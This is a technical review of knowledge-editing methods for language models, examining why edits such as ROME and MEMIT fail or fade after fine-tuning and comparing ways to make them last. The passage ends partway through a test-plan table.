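A failed edit may have been too weak from the start, may have missed some of the places where the model stores the old fact, or may have worked until a later change damaged it. Edit success doesn't distinguish these cases, because each produces a wrong answer. Researchers have proposed four explanations, which lead to different predictions, though more than one can be true.

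| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Suppression: the old fact is still in the model and the edit drowns it out | Removing or bypassing the edit brings the old answer back |
| Activation drift: fine-tuning moves the hidden states much further than the edit did | The edits that moved the hidden states least fail first |
| Unprotected null space: fine-tuning can freely change the directions AlphaEdit writes to | AlphaEdit loses more edits than MEMIT, and the damage lies in those directions |
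| Narrow storage: an edit rests on one phrasing and one layer, while facts from the original training are spread out | Edits fail when the wording changes or when training reaches that layer, while original facts hold |

### One mask for many edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues ask why ROME can change a model's answer by editing a single layer, even though earlier work suggests that a transformer can retrieve a fact by several routes and that later layers partly make up for a disabled one. They hypothesize that the edit leaves the old fact in place and adds a signal strong enough to suppress it.

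To test this, they looked for weights that every edit depends on. They made 3,000 separate ROME edits from CounterFact and trained one binary mask $K$ for all of them. Multiplying the edited matrix $W'$ by the mask entry by entry, $W' \odot K$, sets some weights to zero and keeps the rest. The training loss favours masks that make the old object more probable than the new one and keep the output close to the unedited model's. It also penalises pruning more than 10% of the matrix. For MEMIT, they trained the mask on a batch of 1,000 edits and applied it only to the last edited layer.

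The table shows how the finished masks affected edits that weren't used in training. A matching top prediction means the masked model's most probable next token is the same as the unedited model's.

| Method and model | Weights pruned in the layer (%) | Old object preferred, no mask (%) | Old object preferred, with mask (%) | Matching top prediction, with mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 0.2 | 82 | 77 |
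| ROME, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 0.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 1.7 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 7.2 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 8.8 | 0.2 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 0.0 | 70 | 60 |

These unseen edits come from the same ten relations as the training edits, so the mask might be specific to those relations rather than to editing in general. Holmov and colleagues therefore also tested the ROME masks on 1,000 edits from ten other relations. The old object became the more probable one in 77% of cases in GPT-2 XL, close to the original result, but in only 59% of cases in LLaMA-3.2.

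Reversing an edit doesn't by itself prove suppression, because an edit adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$, and anyone who knows $\Delta$ can subtract it to recover the old model. Subtraction doesn't explain why a mask with one fixed set of positions also works on unseen edits.

Only 18% of the weights that the mask prunes to reverse edits are ones that ROME changed a lot. At the other positions, setting the weight to zero mostly removes its value from before the edit. Some of the reversal may therefore come from altering the original layer in a way that counteracts edits. A simpler test by Holmov and colleagues also suggests this. When they pruned the largest weights of the edited matrix, setting them to zero reversed far more edits than restoring their original values.

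Edits can't depend only on shared weights. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) made 100 edits in a model and then reversed chosen ones, one or 50 at a time, by shrinking parts of the edited matrix's leading singular components. This would be impossible if the edits had no separable parts.

### Do edits need extra attention?

Holmov and colleagues propose a mechanism they call overattention. They measured how much each layer adds to the answer's score by reading the layer's output as if it came from the end of the network. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP contributed 4.55 to the score after a ROME edit, compared with a baseline of 0.13. Later attention layers then added much more than usual, while later MLPs changed little. In LLaMA-3.2, the surge occurred mainly in attention layers 19 to 21. The mask removed the surge in both models.

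These measurements don't show that the model pays more attention to the subject. An attention head's output is a weighted sum

$$\sum_j a_j z_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $z_j$ is the information the head takes from that token. An edit that enlarges $z_j$ at the subject raises the head's contribution even if every $a_j$ stays the same.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found, in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, that excess attention helps an edit leak into other answers. They edited GPT-J with ROME, for example to move the Eiffel Tower to New York, and asked two kinds of question whose answers the edit shouldn't change. One kind asked about another property of the tower, such as its colour. The other stated the edited fact and then asked where a different landmark is. The more the attention weights had shifted, the higher the probability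 the model gave to "New York", with correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. Restoring the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers cut the probability of the wrong answer by 54% in one test and 90% in the other.

It is less clear that a successful edit needs overattention. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to ROME that discourages heads from attending to the subject more than any head in the same layer of the unedited model did. In GPT-J, edit success fell from 99.88% to 99.76% and paraphrase success from 99.6% to 96.4%. On questions about the subject's other properties, the correct answer beat the edited one 28% of the time, up from 12% without the penalty but below the 80% before any edit. If edits worked because of overattention, restraining it should have lowered edit and paraphrase success more. But the penalty only reduces the excess, and edit success here only compares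 two probabilities, so an edit could weaken without lowering it. A more direct test would restore the unedited model's attention weights while the edited model answers the editing prompt itself.

Holmov and colleagues base their claim that the mechanism is necessary on a different experiment. They kept the mask active while ROME made new edits, and edit success fell from 98% to 38%, a large drop that still left more than a third of the edits working. ROME also computes its update by a fixed formula and doesn't search for other weights when some are blocked. The result shows that ROME relies on the masked weights, but another editor might work without them. A random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from disabling any tenth of the layer.

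The LLaMA-3.2 figures need particular caution because the new object's average probability after ROME edits was about 0.02%, far too low for a successful edit. The measurement may have used the wrong token, such as the name without its leading space. The share of matching top predictions doesn't depend on that token, so it is the safer figure for this model.

### Old answers that return through the prompt

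*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* examines where the old answer comes from when an edited model reverts to it. Xie, Cao and colleagues put one of three texts before the editing prompt: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question containing the old fact, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" After the Wikipedia summaries, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the old answer for 55% of ROME's edits, 53% of MEMIT's and 73% of AlphaEdit's. Ordinary edits would revert less often, because the researchers built the test set from cases that reverted after edits with ROME, MEMIT or MEND.

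They then copied hidden states from the run with the added text into the run without it. In the early layers, the added text weakened the new answer at the subject's last token. The old answer appeared only later, when certain attention heads carried it to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Switching those heads off after ROME edits lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% but raised the new answer's only from 16% to 21%. The old answer was still more likely than the new one, so the heads are only part of the cause.

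All three texts name or describe the old answer, so the heads may have copied it from the prompt instead of retrieving it from the model's memory. Park and colleagues found that even an unedited model often adopts a false answer after one sentence that mentions it. Adding a text about a third answer would help distinguish copying from recall.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*. They trained a prefix of 16 vectors to bring back the old answers to 1,000 edited facts. The model receives these vectors before the prompt, as if they were words. They then tested the same prefix on 1,000 other edits, whose answers it couldn't contain. Without changing any weights, the prefix restored the unedited model's top prediction in an average of 80% of cases across three models and five editing methods. For AlphaEdit, the figure was between 80% and 85%. A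 version made of ordinary text tokens achieved 49%.

A ROME edit shifts a layer's output less when the prompt's key $q$ overlaps less with the edited key $k$, so a prefix that changes $q$ enough can bypass the edit. Baser and colleagues measured the length of the shift, $\|\Delta q\|$, in models edited with MEMIT. The prefix reduced it by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. When they gave the prefix to both the edited and the unedited model, the two models' final hidden states were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, compared with between 0.66 and 0.80 without the prefix.

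Bypassing the edit isn't the whole explanation, because $\|\Delta q\|$ shrank by a similar amount for facts that the prefix failed to recover. The 80% figure overstates how many old facts came back. Unedited GPT-2 XL completed only 22% of the facts in the recall test correctly, so many of its restored predictions were probably other words, such as "the". The masks' matching top predictions have the same weakness. The prefix also raised the average recall of unedited models from 36% to 55%, which suggests that it works partly as a general prompt for stating facts.

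The same edit can therefore overwrite a fact for one key and only suppress it in the model as a whole. For the exact key $k$, ROME completely replaces the layer's old output, since $W'k = v$. The layer behaves as before for keys that overlap little with $k$, and the other layers' weights don't change, so the model can still have other ways to retrieve the old fact.

### What fine-tuning does to the hidden states

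The prefix changes the model's input, whereas fine-tuning changes its weights. Cheng and colleagues compared the hidden states of edited and fine-tuned models with those of the original on 80 prompts, half about edited facts and half from the fine-tuning tasks. Fine-tuning moved the states much further than editing did. Editing mostly affected the edited layers and later ones, while fine-tuning affected nearly the whole network. The two shifts were almost at right angles to each other. Cheng and colleagues infer that the larger shift from fine-tuning overwrites the smaller one from editing.

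The sizes and angles are measurements, but the overwriting is a conjecture, and the right angle is weak support for it. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine typically differs from zero by only about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. A perpendicular shift also leaves the edit's own component alone. If the edit adds $e$ to the hidden state and fine-tuning adds $f$, with $e \cdot f = 0$, then

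$$(e + f)\cdot e = e \cdot e.$$

A large $f$ can still dilute the edit, because the model rescales hidden states before each block processes them. Suppose the original state has length 10, the edit adds 2 and fine-tuning adds 6, all at right angles to each other. The edit's share of the total length falls from $2/\sqrt{104}$, about 0.20, to $2/\sqrt{140}$, about 0.17. That much dilution would rarely erase an edit. A small part of $f$ that opposes $e$ could do more damage, as could changes in how later layers process the state.

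The choice of prompts also exaggerates the contrast, since fine-tuning is bound to move the states for its own tasks. When Cheng and colleagues plotted the two groups of prompts separately for GPT-J, the fine-tuned models were clearly separate from the others on the task prompts, but all the models were mixed together on prompts about edited facts.

Comparing 20 edits that survived fine-tuning with 20 that didn't is more useful. The lost edits had moved the hidden states less, as the drift explanation predicts. But the sample is small, and some third factor could make an edit both weak and easy to lose. Cheng and colleagues also say that the lost edits pointed slightly more in the direction of fine-tuning. However, the curves they cite for this are labeled in the figure as the surviving edits, so the finding can't be used until someone resolves the contradiction.

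### Is AlphaEdit's null space a weak spot?

In tests by Cheng and colleagues, AlphaEdit generally lost more edits to fine-tuning than MEMIT did. They suggest this may be because AlphaEdit writes its changes into the null space, the directions in which a sample of old keys has almost no component. Changes in those directions barely affect the model's output on other text, so the training loss doesn't penalise them and fine-tuning can freely alter the weights there. This explanation is a conjecture, because Cheng and colleagues measured the loss of edits but not how fine-tuning changes the weights in those directions.

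The argument also has a gap. In plain gradient descent, each training token changes a weight matrix by a multiple of $\delta u^T$, where $u$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the error signal. Let $P$ be the projection onto the null space. If no input has a component there, so that $Pu = 0$, the total change $D$ satisfies

$$DP = -\eta\sum \delta\,(Pu)^T = 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Directions that the fine-tuning text never uses get no penalty, but they also get no change, and an edit stored there would be safe from direct damage.

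Common training methods don't follow this rule exactly. LoRA adds a product $BA$ in which $A$ starts with random entries, so the product also acts on directions that never occur in the text. Adam, a standard optimiser, rescales the gradient of each weight separately, which has a similar effect. If changes in these directions were the main cause of damage, LoRA should remove more AlphaEdit edits than full fine-tuning. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, it mostly did in GPT-J, but full fine-tuning removed more in Llama-2 and GPT-2 XL, although it also changes all the other layers.

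An edit may also fail because earlier layers have changed. An edited key may have only a small component in the null space, so AlphaEdit has to multiply that component by a large weight. For example, if the key is $(1, 0.1)$ and the first axis is protected, the edit needs a weight of 10 on the second axis to add 1 to the output. If fine-tuning of the earlier layers then moves the key to $(1, 0.05)$, a shift of about 5% of its length, the edit loses half its effect. Restoring the earlier layers' weights from before fine-tuning would test this. If the edits come back, the keys had moved and the stored values were intact.

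### One phrasing and one layer

Wen and Zhang attribute the fragility of edits to how the model learned each fact. The model was originally trained on many phrasings of a fact and probably stores it across several layers, but an edit usually comes from a single phrasing and changes only one or a few layers.

They edited layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then fine-tuned only five neighbouring layers at a time. The model lost the largest number of edited facts when those five layers were centred on layer 10. Their position made little difference to how many facts it lost from its original training. When they fine-tuned only the layers after layer 40, edited facts lasted as well as original ones.

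In Wen and Zhang's tests, fine-tuned models lost ROME's edits more often than facts from their original training. After editing with ROME, the new answers had an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for original facts, so low confidence can't explain the difference.

Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the layers AlphaEdit hadn't changed removed more of its edits from Llama-2 than fine-tuning every layer did, which seems to contradict the layer explanation. They suggest that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each. This result and Wen and Zhang's can both be right, because an edit also depends on the layers around it. The layers below must keep producing roughly the same key, and the layers above must keep using the value in the same way. Wen and Zhang's most successful setting changed only the end of the network, while Cheng and colleagues changed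 layers on both sides of the edit.

The evidence about phrasing is less direct, because Wen and Zhang didn't vary it. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents helped a model apply a false fact widely, but they didn't fine-tune the model afterwards to see how long the fact lasted. A single phrasing could be a problem if, as Liu and colleagues argue, an edit only links the subject to the new answer. To measure how much phrasing matters, researchers could make the same edits in the same layer with one phrasing or with twenty, and then fine-tune both models.

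### Why fine-tuning rarely brings the old answer back

Masks, prefixes and some conversations bring the old answer back. If the edit only suppresses that answer, fine-tuning that weakens the edit should also bring it back, but it usually doesn't.

Wen and Zhang edited models with ROME, then fine-tuned them on ordinary web text and tracked how their answers changed. The new answer quickly lost probability, the old one stayed improbable, and another answer of the same kind became the most likely. In one case, the edit changed the model's answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. Before the edit, the model gave Microsoft a probability of 26% and Nokia 20%. The edit raised Apple to 99%. After two epochs of fine-tuning, the top answers were Intel at 25%, Nokia at 15% and Google at 8%. Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME is good at erasing old knowledge.

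Cheng and colleagues often saw the same pattern, as with the engraver whose workplace became London. In one of their examples, though, an edit had changed the origin of the programme *Savdhaan India* from India to Poland, and after fine-tuning the model answered India again.

Suppression can produce both outcomes if an edit raises the new answer's score and also lowers the old answer's score. The scores below are invented. The model gives the answer with the highest score.

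| | Apple | Microsoft | Intel | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0 | 3 | 2 | Microsoft |
| After the edit | 8 | −1 | 2 | Apple |
| Whole edit weakened to a fifth | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2 | Microsoft |
| Only the boost to Apple weakened to a fifth | 1.6 | −1 | 2 | Intel |

If fine-tuning weakened every part of an edit equally, the old answer would return. A related wrong answer appears if the boost to the new answer fades while the penalty on the old one stays. Even a small remaining penalty could put Microsoft behind Nokia, because Microsoft led by only six percentage points before the edit.

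A leftover penalty doesn't fully explain the Windows Mobile case. Intel wasn't among the unedited model's top three answers, so something must also have raised its probability. What remains of the edit might make technology companies more likely in general, or the fine-tuning text might have made Intel more likely.

The methods that bring the old answer back also push the model toward it. The masks and prefixes were trained to restore it, and the texts used by Xie and colleagues refer to it. Fine-tuning on unrelated text gives the model no such push. Changing the prompt does not always restore the old answer. In some of the tests with added dialogue by Ma and colleagues, the model gave neither the old answer nor the edited one in most cases where the edit failed.

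Neither the third answers nor the masks therefore settle whether ROME erased the old fact or left it intact. Suppression can account for both results if fine-tuning damages edits unevenly, but nobody has yet tested that directly. One test would be to subtract the original edit $\Delta$ from an edited and fine-tuned model and repeat the question. If the model then outputs Microsoft, the old fact was there all along. If it still outputs Intel, the next step is to test a model that had the same fine-tuning but no edit. If that model also outputs Intel, fine-tuning alone displaced the old fact. That is probably uncommon, because most of the original facts in Wen and Zhang's tests survived fine-tuning.

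### From symptom to likely cause

*ALOE* (2026) distinguishes two tasks, which helps diagnose failed edits. An editor has to write the right value and choose which hidden states should receive it. If that choice is too narrow, the edit doesn't apply to rewordings of the question, and if it is too broad, the edit changes answers to other questions.

Edits in the same batch can also interfere with each other. Cheng and colleagues examined an edit meant to change Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English. The model at first answered "United States" and gave "English" only after fine-tuning. They suspect that other edits in the batch had interfered with this one.

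In the table, $q$ is the key at the subject's last token in the prompt that fails, and $\Delta$ is the change the edit made to the layer.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The edit fails on its own prompt straight away | The value was wrong, or other edits in the batch conflict with it | Make the same edit alone in a fresh model |
| It works on its own prompt but not on rewordings | The address is too narrow | See whether $\|\Delta q\|$ is much smaller for the rewording |
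| The new answer also appears for other questions about the subject | The address is too broad, often with excess attention to the subject | Put the unedited model's attention weights back |
| The old answer returns after the prompt mentions it | Late attention heads recall it or copy it from the prompt | Mention a third answer instead, and try the unedited model too |
| The old answer returns without a mention | The prompt bypasses the edit, or other layers outweigh it | Measure $\|\Delta q\|$: a small value points to a bypass |
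| A related wrong answer appears after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning damaged the edit unevenly | Subtract $\Delta$ and see whether the old answer returns |
| Edited and unedited facts fail together | General damage, for example from norm growth over many edits | Compare perplexity with the unedited model's |

If an edit fails after fine-tuning, a tester who kept a copy of the edited model can narrow down the cause further by restoring its weights a few layers at a time. If restoring the edited layer brings the new answer back, fine-tuning had damaged the stored value. If restoring the layers below it brings the answer back, the key had changed. If restoring the layers above it does, those layers had stopped using the value correctly. With LoRA this is quick, because leaving out a layer's added matrices restores that layer.

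## Choosing a method whose edits last

The simplest way to protect an edit from fine-tuning is to make it afterward. Editing methods work on models that have had further training, since many of their tests use the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen. But a company that edits last has to repeat the edits for every copy it fine-tunes, instead of editing the base model once so that every copy starts with them. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* warns about this extra work.

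### When to edit

Suppose a company has $n$ fine-tuned copies of a base model, and each edit costs $c$ and testing each copy costs $t$. Every copy needs testing whether the company edits before or after fine-tuning. Editing the base model before fine-tuning therefore costs $c + nt$, while editing each copy afterwards costs $nc + nt$, which is $(n-1)c$ more.

The amount of work this takes depends on the method. At about two seconds per fact on GPT-2 XL, ROME would take under seven minutes to make 200 edits. MEMIT and AlphaEdit also rely on statistics about old keys, and collecting these again for each copy is safest because fine-tuning can change the keys. MEND's editor network may also need retraining.

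Editing before fine-tuning makes sense when someone else, such as a customer, does the fine-tuning, but the kind of fine-tuning affects how many edits survive. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* found that full fine-tuning removed a much larger share of edits than LoRA or DoRA. Fine-tuning on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, did more damage than fine-tuning on commonsense questions. With MEND, making more edits also increased the share lost. Fine-tuning only the last layers can also help preserve edits, as it did in Wen and Zhang's test on GPT-2 XL, but it limits what the model can learn.

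A company that fine-tunes the same model repeatedly can also keep an unedited version. Each month it fine-tunes that version, makes a copy and applies the full list of edits to the copy before release. The edits never go through fine-tuning and don't build up from month to month, so there is less need for remedies such as norm anchors. However, the company must do a full round of editing and testing every month.

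### How to present the fact

ROME and MEMIT learn each fact from one short prompt, and adding rewordings of that prompt is an easy improvement. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) trained an editor network with and without paraphrases. With paraphrases, edit success stayed the same, but accuracy on reworded inputs improved by more than 70% in fact-checking and more than 30% in question answering.

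Those figures describe the model just after the edit. Wen and Zhang suspect that an edit made with only one phrasing is also easier to lose in later fine-tuning, but they didn't test edits made with paraphrases.

Varied wording also helps a model use a fact, not just recite it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They compared training that repeated the same statement in two formats with training on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

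Each answer received two scores. The strict score required the right conclusion, while the lenient score also accepted an answer that stated the fact but didn't answer the question. After training on repeated statements, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one, so the models often stated the fact but failed to apply it. Varied examples reduced the gap to 3 or 4 points. Training eight times as long on the repeated statement didn't consistently improve the models' ability to apply the fact.

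Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, go further by training the model on questions that require the new fact as an intermediate step. To teach it that Robert Sterling now runs McDonald's, they have another model write a short background story about the change. The model being edited then recalls related facts, such as the company's slogan, and turns them into questions like "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" A filter removes questions that don't depend on the new fact.

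The training method is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Here both start as the same model, but the teacher always sees the story $c$ along with the question $q$, while the student usually sees only the question. Training minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(r\mid c,q)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(r\mid q)\big),$$

a measure of how far the student's probabilities for a response $r$ are from the teacher's. The student can match the teacher only by storing what the story says in its weights, which here means in an added LoRA.

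The table gives results for Qwen3-32B on realistic updates, such as new chief executives, when the model answers without reasoning step by step. The last column uses question templates that didn't appear in training.

| Method | Reworded question (%) | Other facts preserved (%) | Question that uses the fact (%) | The same, in a new form (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7 | 76.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
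| MEMIT | 61.7 | 80.7 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 85.9 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Fine-tuning on reworded direct questions | 100 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 80.2 |
| Distillation with direct questions | 98.2 | 91.7 | 88.7 | 85.3 |
| Distillation with reasoning questions | 99.4 | 90.4 | 93.8 | 94.1 |

Replacing locate-then-edit methods with training on many questions gives the largest improvement. Adding reasoning questions gives another 5 to 9 points. It also raised accuracy on questions that combine several new facts from 62.5% to 71.9%, but judging by the scores, this test seems to have had only 32 questions, so the difference is three answers. The table doesn't show how much the stories contribute.

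When the reasoning-question method was used to add MQuAKE's false facts, the edited model answered only 36.0% of multi-step questions correctly, but it preserved 83.3% of neighbouring facts, compared with 52.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method's extra work may therefore be more worthwhile when a new fact conflicts with what the model learned earlier.

The method requires producing a story for each fact, generating and filtering questions, sampling the teacher's answers and training a LoRA on a large model. Simple rewordings achieve much of the benefit with less work. In a control by O'Neill and colleagues, training on 24 varied recall and rewording prompts, none of which worked through a fact's consequences, cut the gap between lenient and strict scores from 27.4 to 5.4 points. A sensible approach is to start with about two dozen varied examples per fact and add reasoning questions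 for facts that users will need to reason from.

### How to write the fact into the weights

Wen and Zhang made the most direct comparison of how well different methods' edits survive later fine-tuning. They edited Llama-3-8B and then fine-tuned it to follow instructions. The model retained 37.4% of edits made by ROME, 63.4% of edits made by fine-tuning one layer, and 81.5% of edits made by MALMEN, a learned editor that combines the changes for many facts by least squares. In all three cases, it retained about 82% of facts from its original training.

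This result doesn't establish that MALMEN's way of computing an edit is more durable, because the choice of layers may explain part of the difference. MALMEN edited the last six layers, while ROME edited layer 6 and fine-tuning edited layer 1. With only 50 edited facts, the 18-point gap between MALMEN and fine-tuning is also only about twice its standard error. How well edits last also depends on the type of later training. In GPT-2 XL, MALMEN's edits lasted about as well as original facts in three of four kinds of fine-tuning. ROME's edits lasted best when the fine-tuning data consisted of short factual statements like those used for editing.

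Fine-tuning may have a poor reputation as an editing method partly because researchers used it badly. A common editing procedure trains the model on one fact until it has learned it, then moves on to the next. Training on later facts can then overwrite earlier ones. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) returns to the usual fine-tuning practice of going through all the facts several times in small batches, so that training keeps correcting for interference between them. Its method, LocFT-BF, also trains only selected weights. It handled 100,000 edits and models with up to 72 billion parameters without loss of general abilities.

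*Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) made fine-tuning competitive by making two other changes. It computes the training loss only on the new answer, so the model doesn't also learn to reproduce the prompt, and it adds random or similar facts that should stay the same to the training data. Both changes are easy to add to batched training. The main constraint is that batching works best when all the corrections are available at once. If they arrive weekly, someone has to include the old ones in each new round or accept the risks of sequential editing.

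O'Neill and colleagues show how large those risks can be. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty facts one at a time, training a LoRA for each fact and merging it into the weights before training the next. When they then asked about the first nineteen facts, the model answered 1% of questions correctly if it had been trained on repeated statements and 46% if it had been trained on varied examples. On a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

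The experiment taught the model one fact and then ten more, varying the training data for the original fact and for the later facts separately to see which made the difference. This was repeated with 24 original facts and three random seeds. The table shows accuracy on the original fact after the model had been taught all ten later facts.

| Training data for the original fact | Later facts use repeated statements (%) | Later facts use varied examples (%) |
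|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Varying the examples for later facts raised accuracy on the original fact by 37.6 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 28.9 to 46.3. Varying the original fact's own examples lowered that accuracy by 2.4 points, which is consistent with no effect. Adding facts to an edited model therefore calls for as much care over the new training data as over the old.

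This is evidence against Wen and Zhang's idea that a single phrasing makes an edit easier to lose, at least when the later training adds more facts. They mostly fine-tuned on other material, such as web text and film reviews, and the original wording might still matter there.

Update size may explain why varied examples did less harm to earlier facts. O'Neill and colleagues point out that 24 training steps on one sentence change the weights more in total than 24 steps on varied examples. If size is the cause, smaller updates might protect old facts as well as variety does. A test that compares the two kinds of training at the same total weight change would show whether the benefit comes from update size or from variety itself.

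The model retained some effect of training on many of the forgotten facts. Among facts taught by repetition that the model could no longer use in any answer, a typical statement of the fact kept 69% of the increase in log-probability from its original training. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact. Training each LoRA to use different input directions from earlier ones didn't clearly help. Accuracy on questions that apply or combine facts was 46.7% with this restriction and 44.4% without it.

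Even with varied examples, training the model on twenty facts lowered its score on 100 general questions from 81.0% to 62.3%, a large loss for so few facts. The edits were full LoRA updates to every attention and MLP matrix, so edits confined to fewer weights may not cause the same loss.

Distillation did worse than direct training in this study. Accuracy on earlier facts was 13% when the student trained on answers the teacher had written in advance, and 27% to 31% when the student wrote the answers and the teacher supplied the target probabilities. However, direct training had the advantage of varied examples written by a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, while the distilled answers came from the 4-billion-parameter model itself. The result is therefore a reason to test distillation before relying on it over a long series of updates, but it doesn't contradict the good results Gao and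 colleagues got immediately after editing.

### Keeping facts outside the main weights

An external memory stores the new fact separately from the model and adds it when a relevant input arrives. The simplest version stores facts as text and retrieves them into the prompt, as SCR does. Fine-tuning can't damage the stored text, but it can make the model less likely to follow it.

GRACE saves the hidden state that an edited prompt produces at one layer, along with a replacement output. It uses the replacement when a later input's hidden state is close enough to the saved one. Rewording the prompt can move the hidden state too far away, which probably explains why GRACE did so badly when Yang and colleagues added task instructions. Fine-tuning the earlier layers could cause the same problem by moving the hidden state. WISE writes edits into a copy of one MLP matrix and routes each input to either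 the copy or the original, so it can also route an input to the wrong one.

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a memory that is already part of some recent models, including LongCat-Flash-Lite. At each position, such a model looks up learned vectors for the n-grams (short token sequences) that end there. EngramEdit changes only these vectors.

The model first writes several rewordings of the edited prompt. Gradient descent then finds a change to the memory's output, at the last token of the subject, that makes the model give the new answer to all of them. The next step is to divide that change among the n-grams. Let $A_{pj}$ be 1 if wording $p$ uses n-gram $j$ and 0 otherwise, let each row of $B$ be the change wanted for one wording, and let the rows $u_j$ of $U$ be the changes to the stored vectors. EngramEdit minimises

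$$\|AU-B\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j\|u_j\|^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad U = (A^TA+\Lambda)^{-1}A^TB,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of penalties $\lambda_j$. Short and common n-grams get larger penalties because they also occur in many unrelated sentences.

Suppose the edited prompt contains "the employer of Alex" and the wanted change is 1. For simplicity, this example counts only two- and three-word sequences, with a penalty of 1 for "of Alex" and 0.1 for "employer of Alex". The formula changes "of Alex" by 0.08 and "employer of Alex" by 0.83, so the prompt gets 92% of the wanted change. "The boss of Alex" shares only the shorter sequence and gets 8%, and "the firm that hired Alex" shares neither and gets none of it.

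Adding "the boss of Alex" to the rewordings gives both phrases 92%. It also raises the change for "of Alex" to 0.15, and that change now affects "a friend of Alex". More rewordings therefore reduce missed lookups but can increase leakage.

Cai and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite in batches. They report 99.5% edit success, 97.0% paraphrase success and 85.2% neighbourhood success, compared with 86.8% neighbourhood success for the unedited model. Fine-tuning the same kind of memory on the original prompts alone gave almost the same edit success but only 59.1% paraphrase success. These scores only compare the probabilities of the old and new answers.

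About 2% of the reworded test prompts activated none of the vectors changed for their fact, and these prompts accounted for half of all paraphrase failures. Edits also affected unrelated questions, where more than 92% of new errors involved a changed vector. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. Its score fell most on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

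Cai and colleagues tested whether edits survive further edits. Later fine-tuning can't change an n-gram's address, because the address is the text itself. This is an advantage over ROME and GRACE. But fine-tuning could change how later layers use the stored vector, or overwrite the vector if the memory is also trained. Freezing the memory would prevent only the overwriting. The method also requires a model with this kind of memory, so it can't be used on an ordinary Llama model.

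The table groups the evidence by whether the edited model was later fine-tuned or edited again. The outcomes use different measures, so methods can't be ranked across the two groups.

| Way of storing the fact | Later change | Model | Outcome | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B | 37.4% of edits retained | Seconds per fact |
| Fine-tuning one layer | Fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B | 63.4% retained | Up to 25 training steps per fact |
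| MALMEN | Fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B | 81.5% retained | Training an editor network |
| LocFT-BF | Up to 100,000 edits | Up to 72B parameters | General abilities preserved | Batched training on the corrections |
| Varied examples, direct training | 20 facts in sequence | Qwen3-4B | 46% correct on earlier facts | 24 examples per fact, loss of general ability |
| Distillation on the student's own answers | 20 facts in sequence | Qwen3-4B | 27–31% correct on earlier facts | Generating answers during training |
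| EngramEdit | 2,000 edits | LongCat-Flash-Lite | 97.0% paraphrase success | A model with n-gram memory |

### A test plan for 200 corrections

Suppose a company has 200 corrections to make to a customer-support model, which it fine-tunes every month with LoRA on new conversations. Before choosing a schedule, it can do a trial run with the last three months of data. The sample sizes and pass marks below are illustrative.

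For each correction, the team writes 24 varied training examples and sets aside three other rewordings, a question that requires using the fact, and a prompt that mentions the old answer first. It also chooses 400 facts that the model already answers correctly and that should not change, half closely related to the corrections and half random. The team then searches the monthly data for the old answers and corrects them.

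The team then compares two schedules:

- **Edit first:** make all 200 edits once, then fine-tune the edited model on each of the three months in turn.
- **Edit last:** fine-tune an unedited model on the same three months, and after each month apply all 200 edits to a copy.

The second schedule already produces an unedited model with the same fine-tuning, so the team can use that model as the control for both schedules. Every model writes free-form answers in the format customers use. Another language model judges the answers, and a person checks 50 of them.

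| Test | Questions | Illustrative pass mark | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, after editing | 200 | 190 correct | Repeat the failed edits alone in a fresh copy |
| Rewordings, after editing | 600, three per fact | At least two of three correct for 180 facts | Add more varied examples |
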